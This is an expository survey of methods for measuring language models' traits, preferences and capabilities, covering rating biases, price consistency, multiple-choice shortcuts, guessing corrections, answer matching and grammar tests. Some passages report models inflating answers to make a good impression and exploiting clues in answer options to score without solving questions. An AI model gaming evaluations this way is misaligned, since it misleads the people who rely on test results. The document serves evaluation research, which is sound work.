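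## Measuring a model's preferences and traits by ratings

In a rating questionnaire, the respondent reads one statement at a time and rates how well it describes them. Each rating depends on both how the model judges the statement and how it uses the scale, and the researcher has to separate the two.

### Running a rating questionnaire

Researchers have often used rating questionnaires to measure the Big Five, which are the personality traits openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The same procedure works for a preference, such as how much a model likes debugging:

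1. The researcher writes several statements about the trait or preference. Some are reverse-worded, so that agreement indicates a low level. "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" indicates its absence. For debugging, the statements might be "I would enjoy finding this bug" and "I would rather leave this bug to someone else".
2. The researcher labels the points of the scale, for example from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), and asks for a single number with no other text.
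3. The model rates each statement in a fresh context, without seeing its earlier answers. Otherwise it might match later ratings to earlier ones and look more consistent than it is.
4. The researcher repeats the questions with other wordings and with the scale in both directions.
5. To score the answers, the researcher subtracts each reverse-worded rating from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and averages the results.

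Repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0 adds little information. Didenko and colleagues put each of 225 two-option questions to most of their models 30 times at this setting, and the answers hardly varied. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Higher temperatures produce more variation but can also change the scores. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) gave six models a Big Five questionnaire and found that neuroticism and extraversion scores depended on the temperature. Researchers should therefore report the temperature and vary the wording in most of their repetitions.

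Several response biases can affect the ratings, and each leaves a different trace in the data.

| Bias | What the ratings look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with any statement | High ratings for both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" | Add reverse-worded statements |
| Social desirability | Every trait score lies towards the desirable end, and reverse-worded statements confirm it | Compare honest answers with answers meant to impress |
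| Preference for the middle | Mostly 3s, whatever the statement | Add statements that clearly call for a high or low rating |
| Preference for a certain number | One number dominates, even after the labels are reversed | Reverse the labels |
| Different use of the scale | Two models rank the items alike, but one uses only 5 to 7 and the other 1 to 7 | Have all models rate items whose level is known |

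### Agreement regardless of content

If a model tends to give high ratings whatever the statement, its ratings of ordinary and reverse-worded statements both rise. A real trait moves them in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this difference to separate the two. On a five-point scale, with F as the average rating of the ordinary statements and R as the average rating of the reverse-worded ones before any conversion,

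trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model's ratings average 4.0 for statements that indicate neuroticism and 3.4 for reverse-worded ones. Its trait score is 3.3, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 0.7. The model would have scored 4.0 and looked anxious on a questionnaire with only ordinary statements, but scored 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and looked calm on one with only reverse-worded statements.

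The correlation between F and R across respondents shows whether the trait or the bias varies more. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F then tend to have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under this model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variance between respondents, where ρ is the correlation.

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, so bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance. Among 56 language models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, and bias accounted for 81% to 90%. Without the five models that gave the same number for every statement, the correlations still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74.

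These percentages depend on both how biased the respondents are and how much they differ in the trait. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.4 among both people and models, while the trait has a standard deviation of 1 among people but only 0.2 among models. Bias then accounts for 14% of the variance among people and 80% among models. The high percentage for models therefore shows that the questionnaire is poor at telling them apart, but it doesn't by itself show that they are more biased than people.

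Meyer and colleagues found that the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The 46 open models were more biased on average. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

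Only some of the models showed acquiescence, a tendency to agree. Others leaned towards low ratings whatever the statement. Training models to please users is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and the cause remains unknown.

The bias can make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, rises when the answers to different items correlate. If all the statements are worded in the same direction, a general tendency towards high or low ratings is enough to make the answers correlate. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-worded items rose (r = −0.95). Instruments with few or no such items had an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally consider good. For balanced instruments, the correlations were near zero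 and alpha was sometimes negative. Among people, the relation was much weaker (r = −0.41).

Reverse-worded statements may be harder for language models to interpret, since many contain a negation, but leaving out the statements with negations hardly changed the results for the Big Five. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, GPT-5.4 rated 50 Big Five statements in the role of each of 50 fictional characters. The extraversion scale had five statements in each direction and an alpha of 0.98, which is further evidence that at least one capable model can handle reverse-worded statements. However, a high alpha from such role-play doesn't show that the same questionnaire can distinguish between models. Fictional characters differ greatly in extraversion, so these differences could outweigh any bias in the ratings, whereas models answering as themselves may differ very little.

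Replacing ratings with choices does not remove the problem. Meyer and colleagues also used choices between lotteries, where a model that always picks "B" seems to like risk if B is always the riskier option. The models' average bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments, which included both ratings and choices, and 0.30 on the personality questionnaire.

The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-worded statements, so that the bias cancels out of the average. For statements with no natural opposite, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half of the items, but they have not tested it. Reversing the scale would cancel a preference for high numbers but not a preference for agreeing, because a model that always agrees will pick whichever number means "accurate".

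### Middle answers and differences in scale use

If a model rates every statement 3, the formulas above give it a trait score of 3 and a bias of 0, so it looks like an unbiased respondent with an average personality. The distribution of its ratings shows that it gave every statement the same rating, so researchers should publish the distribution along with the averages.

A 3 can also be a sensible answer to an item like "I like to go to parties", which doesn't obviously apply to a language model. The middle of the scale may be the only way to express this. Offering "does not apply" as a separate answer would distinguish these 3s from others. The researcher can also ask the model to play a very anxious character. If it then uses the whole scale, it can give other ratings, so inability doesn't explain its earlier 3s.

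Differences in how models use the scale matter most when researchers compare models. Suppose one model rates debugging, the kettle description and the translation 7, 6 and 5, and another rates them 5, 3 and 1. Taken literally, these ratings mean that the first model likes translating as much as the second likes debugging. A common correction subtracts each model's average and divides by the standard deviation of its ratings. Both models then score +1, 0 and −1. But if the first model really likes all three tasks more, the correction removes that difference too, and ratings lose their main advantage over choices.

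A cumulative model with separate thresholds for each language model can preserve differences in level between language models, but only if some items have the same true level for all of them. Otherwise, the data can't show whether a language model likes everything or just gives high ratings. Descriptions of characters with a specified personality can serve as these shared items, provided that a language model uses the scale the same way when it rates a character as when it rates itself.

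### Social desirability in the two formats

Reverse-worded statements do not reveal social desirability bias. A model biased toward calm-sounding answers rates "I worry about things" low and "I keep my cool" high, as a calm respondent would. Forced choice can reduce this bias if the options sound equally good, but many forced-choice questionnaires don't ensure this.

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a Big Five rating questionnaire with a forced-choice test on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports that the forced-choice test captured differences between the models better and was less affected by temperature. Both properties are useful, but neither establishes validity. A position bias that differs between models could also separate them reliably, and a model with a strong preference for one letter would choose it at almost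 any temperature. Checking validity requires respondents whose true profiles are known.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) met this requirement by having nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 characters with specified Big Five profiles. Each character rated the same 60 statements individually from 1 to 7 and also compared them in 30 pairs, on a graded scale, with the statements in each pair matched for similar desirability. One pair was "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas", and another was "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the desirability scores. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, the scores from each of these two models correlated at 0.95 with human norms.

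The characters completed both versions twice, first instructed to be honest and then to make the best possible impression. The researchers estimated trait scores from the answers and calculated how much each character's scores shifted between the two instructions. They divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts to get an effect size. For example, an average shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an effect size of 1.2. The researchers considered effects up to 0.2 negligible and those above 0.5 too large for the scores to be usable.

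With ratings, all nine models moved towards the desirable end of all five traits. The shifts were consistently large, with average effects above 0.5 for most models. With the matched pairs, average effects were typically below 0.5 and often close to zero. Some models still shifted noticeably, so the pairs reduced the bias without removing it.

Under honest instructions, estimated trait scores often correlated less strongly with the characters' true scores when they came from pairs than when they came from ratings. Most models still reached a correlation of at least 0.50 with the pairs, where the study counts 0.50 as acceptable and 0.70 as strong. Part of the gap may come from test length, since each character gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. If a questionnaire recovers true scores with a correlation of 0.80, halving its length would by itself lower the correlation to about 0.69.

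Matching the statements has another drawback, which adding more pairs of the same kind would not fix. In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. Such pairs make faking hard, but like the earlier pair "I am organised" and "I help others", they hardly distinguish a character who really is kind, organised and calm from one who is none of these things.

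The experiment measures how much models can distort their answers when told to, which may differ from how much they do so without being told. Evaluators worried about models trying to look good should prefer the matched pairs, but the experiment doesn't show that every existing rating is inflated by the same amount.

### Agreement between choices and ratings

When GPT-5.4 played characters, its choices and ratings of ways to handle emotion agreed well where the associations with the characters' personalities were strong. Each scenario in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* offered three strategies: faking an emotion (surface acting), changing what one feels (deep acting) or showing one's real feelings (genuine expression). The table shows how the characters' traits correlated with how often they chose each strategy and with their average rating of it.

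| Trait and strategy | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and deep acting | +0.60 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness and genuine expression | −0.57 | −0.52 |
| Conscientiousness and surface acting | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Emotional stability and deep acting | +0.52 | +0.50 |
| Agreeableness and surface acting | −0.28 (not significant) | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Agreeableness and genuine expression | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |

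For agreeableness, all three correlations were positive with ratings, but two were negative with choices. Agreeable characters may have given slightly higher ratings to everything. Choices can't show such a tendency, because a character who chooses one strategy more often has to choose another less often. None of these correlations was significant. Still, a researcher who finds a trait associated with higher ratings of every option should check for this tendency before interpreting the result as a preference.

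Agreement between formats also doesn't show that either predicts what a model does elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite a benchmark called STONIC, which compared models' ratings on a 40-item values questionnaire with values inferred from their free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation across 14 models was 0.04. They also cite work by Kovač and colleagues, in which models' measured values correlated at less than 0.3 with their choices in a donation task.

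### Whether stated prices add up

Dollar amounts avoid the vagueness of a rating scale because a dollar means the same thing for every item. They also allow a stricter test of consistency. If a model assigns a dollar value to each of two items, the difference should match the amount it gives when asked directly about exchanging one for the other.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and had them answer two kinds of question on that person's behalf. In the first kind, the model gave the maximum price the person would pay for an item. In the second, it was shown two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers.

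Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $360, and the model gives $400 for X and $500 for Y as the most the traveller would pay. X leaves a surplus of $100 and Y leaves $140, so Y is the better offer by $40. When asked what price change would make the two offers equally good, the model should answer that Y could cost $40 more. If it answers that Y would have to be $20 cheaper, it has reversed the preference.

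Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, in separate contexts. This allowed 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question. In the table, a mismatch is a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. In a reversal, both estimates differ significantly from zero, in opposite directions. The last column shows the typical error, as a share of the price, that remained after the researchers gave every hotel room the dollar value that best fitted all the answers.

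| Model | Mismatches (of 48) | Reversals (of 48) | Remaining error for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 (85.4%) | 6 (12.5%) | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 (77.1%) | 4 (8.3%) | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 (83.3%) | 1 (2.1%) | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 (64.6%) | 2 (4.2%) | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 (87.5%) | 5 (10.4%) | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 (41.7%) | 1 (2.1%) | 44.9% |

Qwen had the fewest mismatches but the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. A low number of significant mismatches therefore doesn't show that a model is consistent. The remaining error was smaller for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, but this doesn't show that models are worse at judging hotels, because the hotel questions used only three rooms and had a different structure.

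Ford and colleagues also checked whether answers to exchange questions were consistent with each other. If Y is worth $40 more than X and Z is worth $30 more than Y, then Z should be worth $70 more than X. Depending on the model, 6.2% to 68.8% of these comparisons significantly violated this rule, but the preferred offer was reversed in at most 4.2% of comparisons. The violations were generally smaller than the disagreements that came from combining two different kinds of question. More repetitions would not remove those larger disagreements, because they are present in the average answers.

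Most of the inconsistencies would not change which offer an agent picks, but they would matter if the agent used the dollar amounts to decide how much to bid or what to give up. The study tested models' judgments about someone else's preferences, so it doesn't show how consistently they would report their own. It also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price. People's stated prices also depend on how a question is framed, and the study had no human comparison group, so it's unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

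### Whether forced choice exaggerates value differences

Studies disagree on whether forced choice makes models' values look more distinct than they are (inflation) or less distinct (deflation). Didenko and colleagues summarise the main findings, which are based on different comparisons.

| Work | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Choices before and after correction for order and label bias | Corrected answers are close to random |
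| Kabir and colleagues | Choices and answers without fixed options | Cultural leanings are stronger without fixed options |
| Moore and colleagues | Multiple-choice and open-ended answers | Values are relatively consistent |
| CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values | Choices and a few free-text answers by GPT-4 | Five of six free-text answers take neither side |

Didenko and colleagues classify the first finding as deflation and the second as inflation. But by their description, forced choice made the cultural leanings in the second finding look weaker, which is deflation. The first finding can be read as either inflation or deflation. The original choices exaggerated the differences between models compared with the corrected choices, but the corrected choices may understate those differences if the models have values that this format fails to elicit.

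If the options always appear in the same order, position bias can make two models with the same values appear to differ. It can also hide a real difference in values when the options appear in both orders, because models that always choose the same position all look neutral.

The benchmark by Didenko and colleagues could contain false differences of this kind. The researchers could identify which value each option expressed in 141 of their 225 items, and the option that raised the score came second in 129 of those. The order was fixed in the main experiment, so a model that favoured the second option would score higher. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the researchers no longer have the details needed to judge whether it could have detected a small effect.

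The CDEval result concerns a different kind of inflation. A model can give a balanced answer in free text, but a forced choice records it as taking a side. If it leans slightly the same way on every question, it may choose that side every time, and a weak leaning will look like a strong one. *Mind the Gap* found the same pattern, since models that had to choose in one condition often declined when they could. But someone has to classify open-ended answers, and a classifier that looks for cultural leanings may find them in a balanced reply.

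These findings can therefore all be correct. Forced choice can overstate how firmly a model holds a value and, if position bias is strong, understate how much models differ. To find out which effect is larger for a given set of items, a researcher would have to give the same models those items as choices in both orders, as choices with a neutral option, as ratings and as open-ended questions. A share of choices and an average rating have different units, so the researcher should compare the formats by how large the differences between models are relative to each format's measurement error.

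## Testing capabilities with and without answer options

A model can reach the right answer on a capability test by working it out, eliminating the alternatives, recognising it or guessing. The test's format determines which of these are possible, and checking the answer against a key doesn't show which one the model used.

### Four ways to ask the same question

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a model can multiply 17 by 23. In the multiple-choice format, the examiner lists 391, 401, 384 and 396 and asks the model to pick the correct one. In the yes/no format, the examiner shows the four numbers one at a time and asks whether each is correct. In the free-answer format, the examiner gives no options and checks whether the model writes 391. The examiner can also check which of the four numbers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of "17 × 23 =", without having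 the model write an answer.

| Format | What a correct answer shows | How a model can succeed without the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model can tell 391 from these three alternatives | Multiply only the last digits (7 × 3 = 21), rule out 384 and 396, and guess |
| Yes/no on each option | The model accepts 391 and rejects the other three | Use partial checks that happen to rule out every wrong option |
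| Free answer | The model can produce 391 | Remember the answer from training, or get a wrong answer past a lenient grader |
| Text probability | "391" is the most probable of the four texts | Favour a number that is common in any context |

A test's format can also make a model seem less capable than it is. If a model judges each of four options separately and is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. A correct free answer may be marked wrong because it is less specific than the reference answer. Scoring options by the probability the model assigns to their text gives it no chance to reason before answering.

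Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared all four formats in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using difficult problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics that software can grade. The model Qwen2.5-7B wrote free-form answers to the problems, and the correctness of those answers served as the ground truth. The researchers then measured how well each format's grades agreed with the ground truth using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

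| Format | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Yes/no on each option | 0.43 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

The yes/no format gave almost the same overall accuracy as matching, about 50% against 52%. But with both figures near one half, a π of 0.43 means that the yes/no verdict was wrong on about 28% of the problems. Two formats can therefore give a model nearly the same score while differing on which problems it can solve. In multiple choice, 85% of the wrong verdicts were on problems that the model got right with options but wrong without them.

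This comparison favours free answers by design, because it uses the correctness of the free answer as the ground truth. Matching also grades the same response that defines the ground truth, while the other formats need a new response, which might differ by chance. The low figure for multiple choice shows that the format measures something other than the ability to produce an answer, but it may still be a good measure of the ability to pick one.

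### Correcting for guessing

If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options on the rest, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives the standard correction:

k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 40% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% of the answers. With ten options, the same score corresponds to knowing 33%.

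The correction overestimates how many answers a model knows when the model can rule out wrong options. Suppose a model knows none of the answers but can rule out two wrong options on 40% of the questions and one on the other 60%. If it guesses among the remaining options, it gets 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 40% of the questions right. The correction again gives 20% known, when the true figure is zero. Tempting wrong options can make the correction underestimate knowledge. A model that knows 20% of the answers and picks a tempting wrong option on every other question scores 20%, which the correction turns into −7%.

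Negative marking corrects for guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. On four-option questions, each wrong answer loses a third of a point, so a blind guess gains nothing on average, and 40 right and 60 wrong answers earn 40 − 20 = 20 points. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) suggests also letting models abstain, which rewards those that recognise the gaps in their knowledge. But a model that has eliminated one wrong option still gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/9 of a point by guessing among the other three. The paper also describes elimination scoring, which measures partial knowledge directly by having the model cross out wrong options until it is unsure.

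Adding answer options lowers the score expected from blind guessing, but the effect on accuracy varies by model and test. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared questions with 5 and 11 options. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o and the Llama models showed no significant difference in the accuracy of their final choices. On a second set of reasoning questions, every model showed a significant difference.

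### Answering from the options alone

Showing a model only the answer options tests whether it needs the question to answer correctly. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the options for each question in eight random orders and picked the right one 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while random guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one.

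Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. The table shows several models' scores on these. The last column gives the score a model would get from its position habits alone, which can differ from 25% because the correct answers were not spread evenly over the four letters. The scores with the question come from a sample of up to 400 of the remaining questions.

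| Model | With the question | Options only | Expected from position habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Nova Pro | 58.0% | 23.2% | 24.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.5% | 20.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 29.2% | 28.7% |

Filtering with one model thus left plenty that a stronger model could use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 24.0 points higher than its preference for certain answer positions would produce alone, and GPT-5.4 scored 10.5 points higher. Llama 3.1 8B appears to beat chance only because it answered "A" 92% of the time and "A" was correct unusually often.

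Moving the correct option to each position in turn shows whether a model uses what the options say, without having to estimate its habit of picking certain letters. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct answer at "A" equals how often it picks "A", and likewise for the other letters, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. On a 400-question sample, they added up to 201% for GPT-5.6 and 143% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet also had a strong habit, scoring 12% with the correct answer at "A" and 65% with it at "D". Shuffling the options cancels such a habit but doesn't remove clues in the wording.

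A model may use legal knowledge to pick the correct option even when it can't see the question. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not how the law is worded. Rejecting it for that reason takes some knowledge of Ukrainian law, even if the model hasn't applied that knowledge to the question. Ovcharov also considered whether the models had memorised the exam, which has been public since 2024. When he hid a wrong option and asked for its text, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. The models were no better at answering those questions from the options alone, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their success.

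A model that sees only the answer options can also work out the missing question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might also infer that the question is about recycling and answer it correctly. The paper's software asks three strong models to answer from the options and to guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models pick the right option and the guessed question differs from the real one. With GPT-5 deciding whether the questions matched, its results agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

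*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that, across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning improved accuracy in 27 when models were given the question and answer options, and in 15 when they were given only the options. The reasoning traces contained some simple shortcuts, but inferring the missing question was among the more common strategies.

Training a model to answer without seeing the question shows how many clues the options contain. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, it reached 39%, against 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder and has ten options per question, many of them written by a language model. The trained model reached 41% on it, against 10% for guessing. After correction for guessing, these scores correspond to 19% and 34%, so the additional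 options made the test easier to exploit. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is closer to what a model would gain from these clues in an ordinary test.

The wording of the options can prevent models from guessing the answer without the question. Ovcharov found that models shown only the options did no better than chance on LEXam, a set of law exams with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. These options are meaningless without the statements, so a model has to read the question.

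### Reading the model's answer

Examiners used to determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities it gave to each option letter as the first token of its response. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this made sense for older models, many of which followed instructions too poorly to write an interpretable answer. A newer model may begin with a sentence instead of a letter. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to the first word of a refusal, 4% to "A" and 6% to the other three letters combined. An examiner who looks only at the letters will give "A" a probability of 40%, although the model would very likely have declined to answer.

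*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities matched the written answers of instruction-tuned models poorly. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were, and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* found that written answers generally scored higher on MMLU than answers taken from first-token probabilities. When a model reasons before answering, the first token is part of the reasoning, so it is little help in predicting the final choice.

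Examiners who instead read the probability of each option's full text have to correct for its length, because longer texts have lower total probabilities. Researchers often do this by averaging the log-probability per token. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, the further correction for common phrases, described earlier, changed the result. The study trained a small model on web pages that each participant had visited and tested whether its answers then matched that person's answers more often. With the average per token, matches rose by 5.0 percentage points. After the correction for common phrases, they fell by 0.8 points, a change that was not significant.

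### Free answers and the case for multiple choice

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing the options before the model reasoned, after it had reasoned, or not at all. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote a free answer. To allow for guessing on four-option questions, the researchers multiplied the free-answer score by 0.75 and added 25 points. Nearly every model still scored higher with options than this adjusted score.

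With answer options, a model could calculate a wrong number and still get the question right by picking the closest option. But for reasoning models, this accounted for only about 23% of the questions they got right with options and wrong without them. Some of the gap might also come from grading, because software can reject a correct free-form answer in an unexpected format.

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. On four-option questions, that statement was the right answer a quarter of the time. When it was, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it only 58% of the time. This suggests the model sometimes relies on the right answer being in the list.

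When models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose immediately, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. Examiners can use this procedure with models whose reasoning they can switch off. Other reasoning models start reasoning again when the options appear, so they can use clues in the options.

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The tested model sees only the question, and a second model decides whether its free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem. To test the method outside mathematics, people graded four then-leading models' free-form answers to 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent matching models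 agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring and judges without a reference agreed with the human graders much less.

Answer matching requires questions that have one correct answer and make sense without their options, which rules out questions like "Which of the following is true?" Filtering out unsuitable questions removed more than half of the original set and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only with a matcher would look suspicious.

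Low cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it used to be. Grading a letter costs almost nothing, but most of the expense comes from generating the model's response. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that responses were longer for multiple-choice questions than for questions without options, because models often solved the problem first and then examined the options if none matched their answer. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, and it cost less with a small matcher.

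Balepur and colleagues argue in a 2025 critique that multiple choice also tests the wrong skill for most purposes. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, while 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. Having a single correct option also doesn't suit subjective questions. In a study they cite of common-sense tests, people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. As an alternative to free answers, they propose asking the model to choose an option and justify it, so that an examiner can spot a lucky guess or give credit for a reasonable argument.

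The critique nevertheless defends multiple choice for testing comprehension and checking objective facts. Some tasks involve choosing among alternatives, such as ranking search results or judging which of two answers is better, and a test for them should offer alternatives too. An examiner can also keep a model from scoring without using the question by giving two questions the same options but different correct answers. One example pairs "the sun" and "rain" with a question about what some aerosols block to lower temperatures and another about what increases moisture. A model that looks only at the options will give the same answer both times, so it earns no points if it must get both questions right to earn one.

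### Grammar tests

Grammar tests are useful for comparing formats because linguists can write two sentences that differ in only one respect. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs for *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) to test whether models understand emphasis. If Sarah considered a green shirt but bought a red one, "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt" is natural, while "Sarah didn't buy the green SHIRT" is odd. He marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

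Each model faced the pairs in three formats:

- **Text probability.** The model is correct if it assigns the better sentence a higher probability in the given context.
- **Forced choice.** The model sees both sentences and picks A or B. Pasternak counterbalanced the order and added the log-probabilities of the right answers from both orders.
- **Yes/no.** The model sees one sentence at a time and says whether it is acceptable. It is correct if the log-odds of "yes" are higher for the better sentence, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't affect the result.

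All 17 models beat chance on text probability, and for the smaller models this format worked significantly better than forced-choice or yes/no questions. Results for both kinds of question generally improved with model size. In five combinations of a larger model and a prompt, forced choice was significantly better than text probability. Gemma 4 31B achieved the highest accuracy, 95.3%, with forced choice. Yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice, especially for larger models. A likely reason is that the model sees only one sentence and has to work out what might be wrong with it. A bias towards "yes" cannot be the cause, because the scoring removes it.

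Pasternak attributes the reversal to what each format requires. A question about grammar also requires the model to understand the instructions and turn its knowledge into an answer, which small models often fail to do even when their probabilities favour the right sentence. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested the same idea in other areas and found that more demanding formats hurt smaller models more. Once a model can handle the question, text probability has its own drawback. Models seldom put words in bold without being asked, so the probability of either sentence partly reflects how unusual the formatting is. In forced choice, the formatting is part of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to produce it.

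To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with random symbols around the emphasised word, which a model would be even less likely to write. Text probability still beat chance for every model, but its accuracy generally fell more than forced choice's did. Forced choice was significantly better in twelve combinations, up from five. Yes/no accuracy stayed near chance. The results fit the explanation, though they come from a single area of grammar.

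Forced choice also gives the model a hint, since seeing the two sentences together reveals that emphasis is the issue. A model might pick the better one without being able to notice misplaced emphasis in an ordinary text. Pasternak also removed the context to check whether the sentences alone gave away the answer. Larger models still did slightly better than chance, so some pairs contained clues, but in every format that worked, models did much better with the context.

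The wording of the question can matter too. With Gemma 4 12B, only one of Pasternak's two forced-choice prompts beat text probability. But *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) tested 150 pairs and found that the prompting strategy had little effect. The type of grammar mattered more, and the models agreed with people more on word forms and sentence structure than on phenomena that depend more on meaning.

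Researchers who compare small and large models using only forced choice may therefore mistake the small models' difficulty with the format for ignorance of grammar. Using only text probability can underrate the large models. Pasternak suggests that the two formats may measure different abilities, with text probability closer to producing language and forced choice closer to understanding it. If so, a disagreement between the formats could reflect a real difference between the model's abilities rather than an error in either test.

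### Rankings and the ceiling of a test

The guessing correction applies the same formula to every model, so it changes their scores but not their order. Rankings change when some models benefit more from a format than others. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on the same questions with multiple choice and with answer matching. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably when they had to write free answers, while several GPT models rose. In their 2026 audit of 12 benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues found that removing questions with writing errors also changed the rankings, and did so more than removing random questions.

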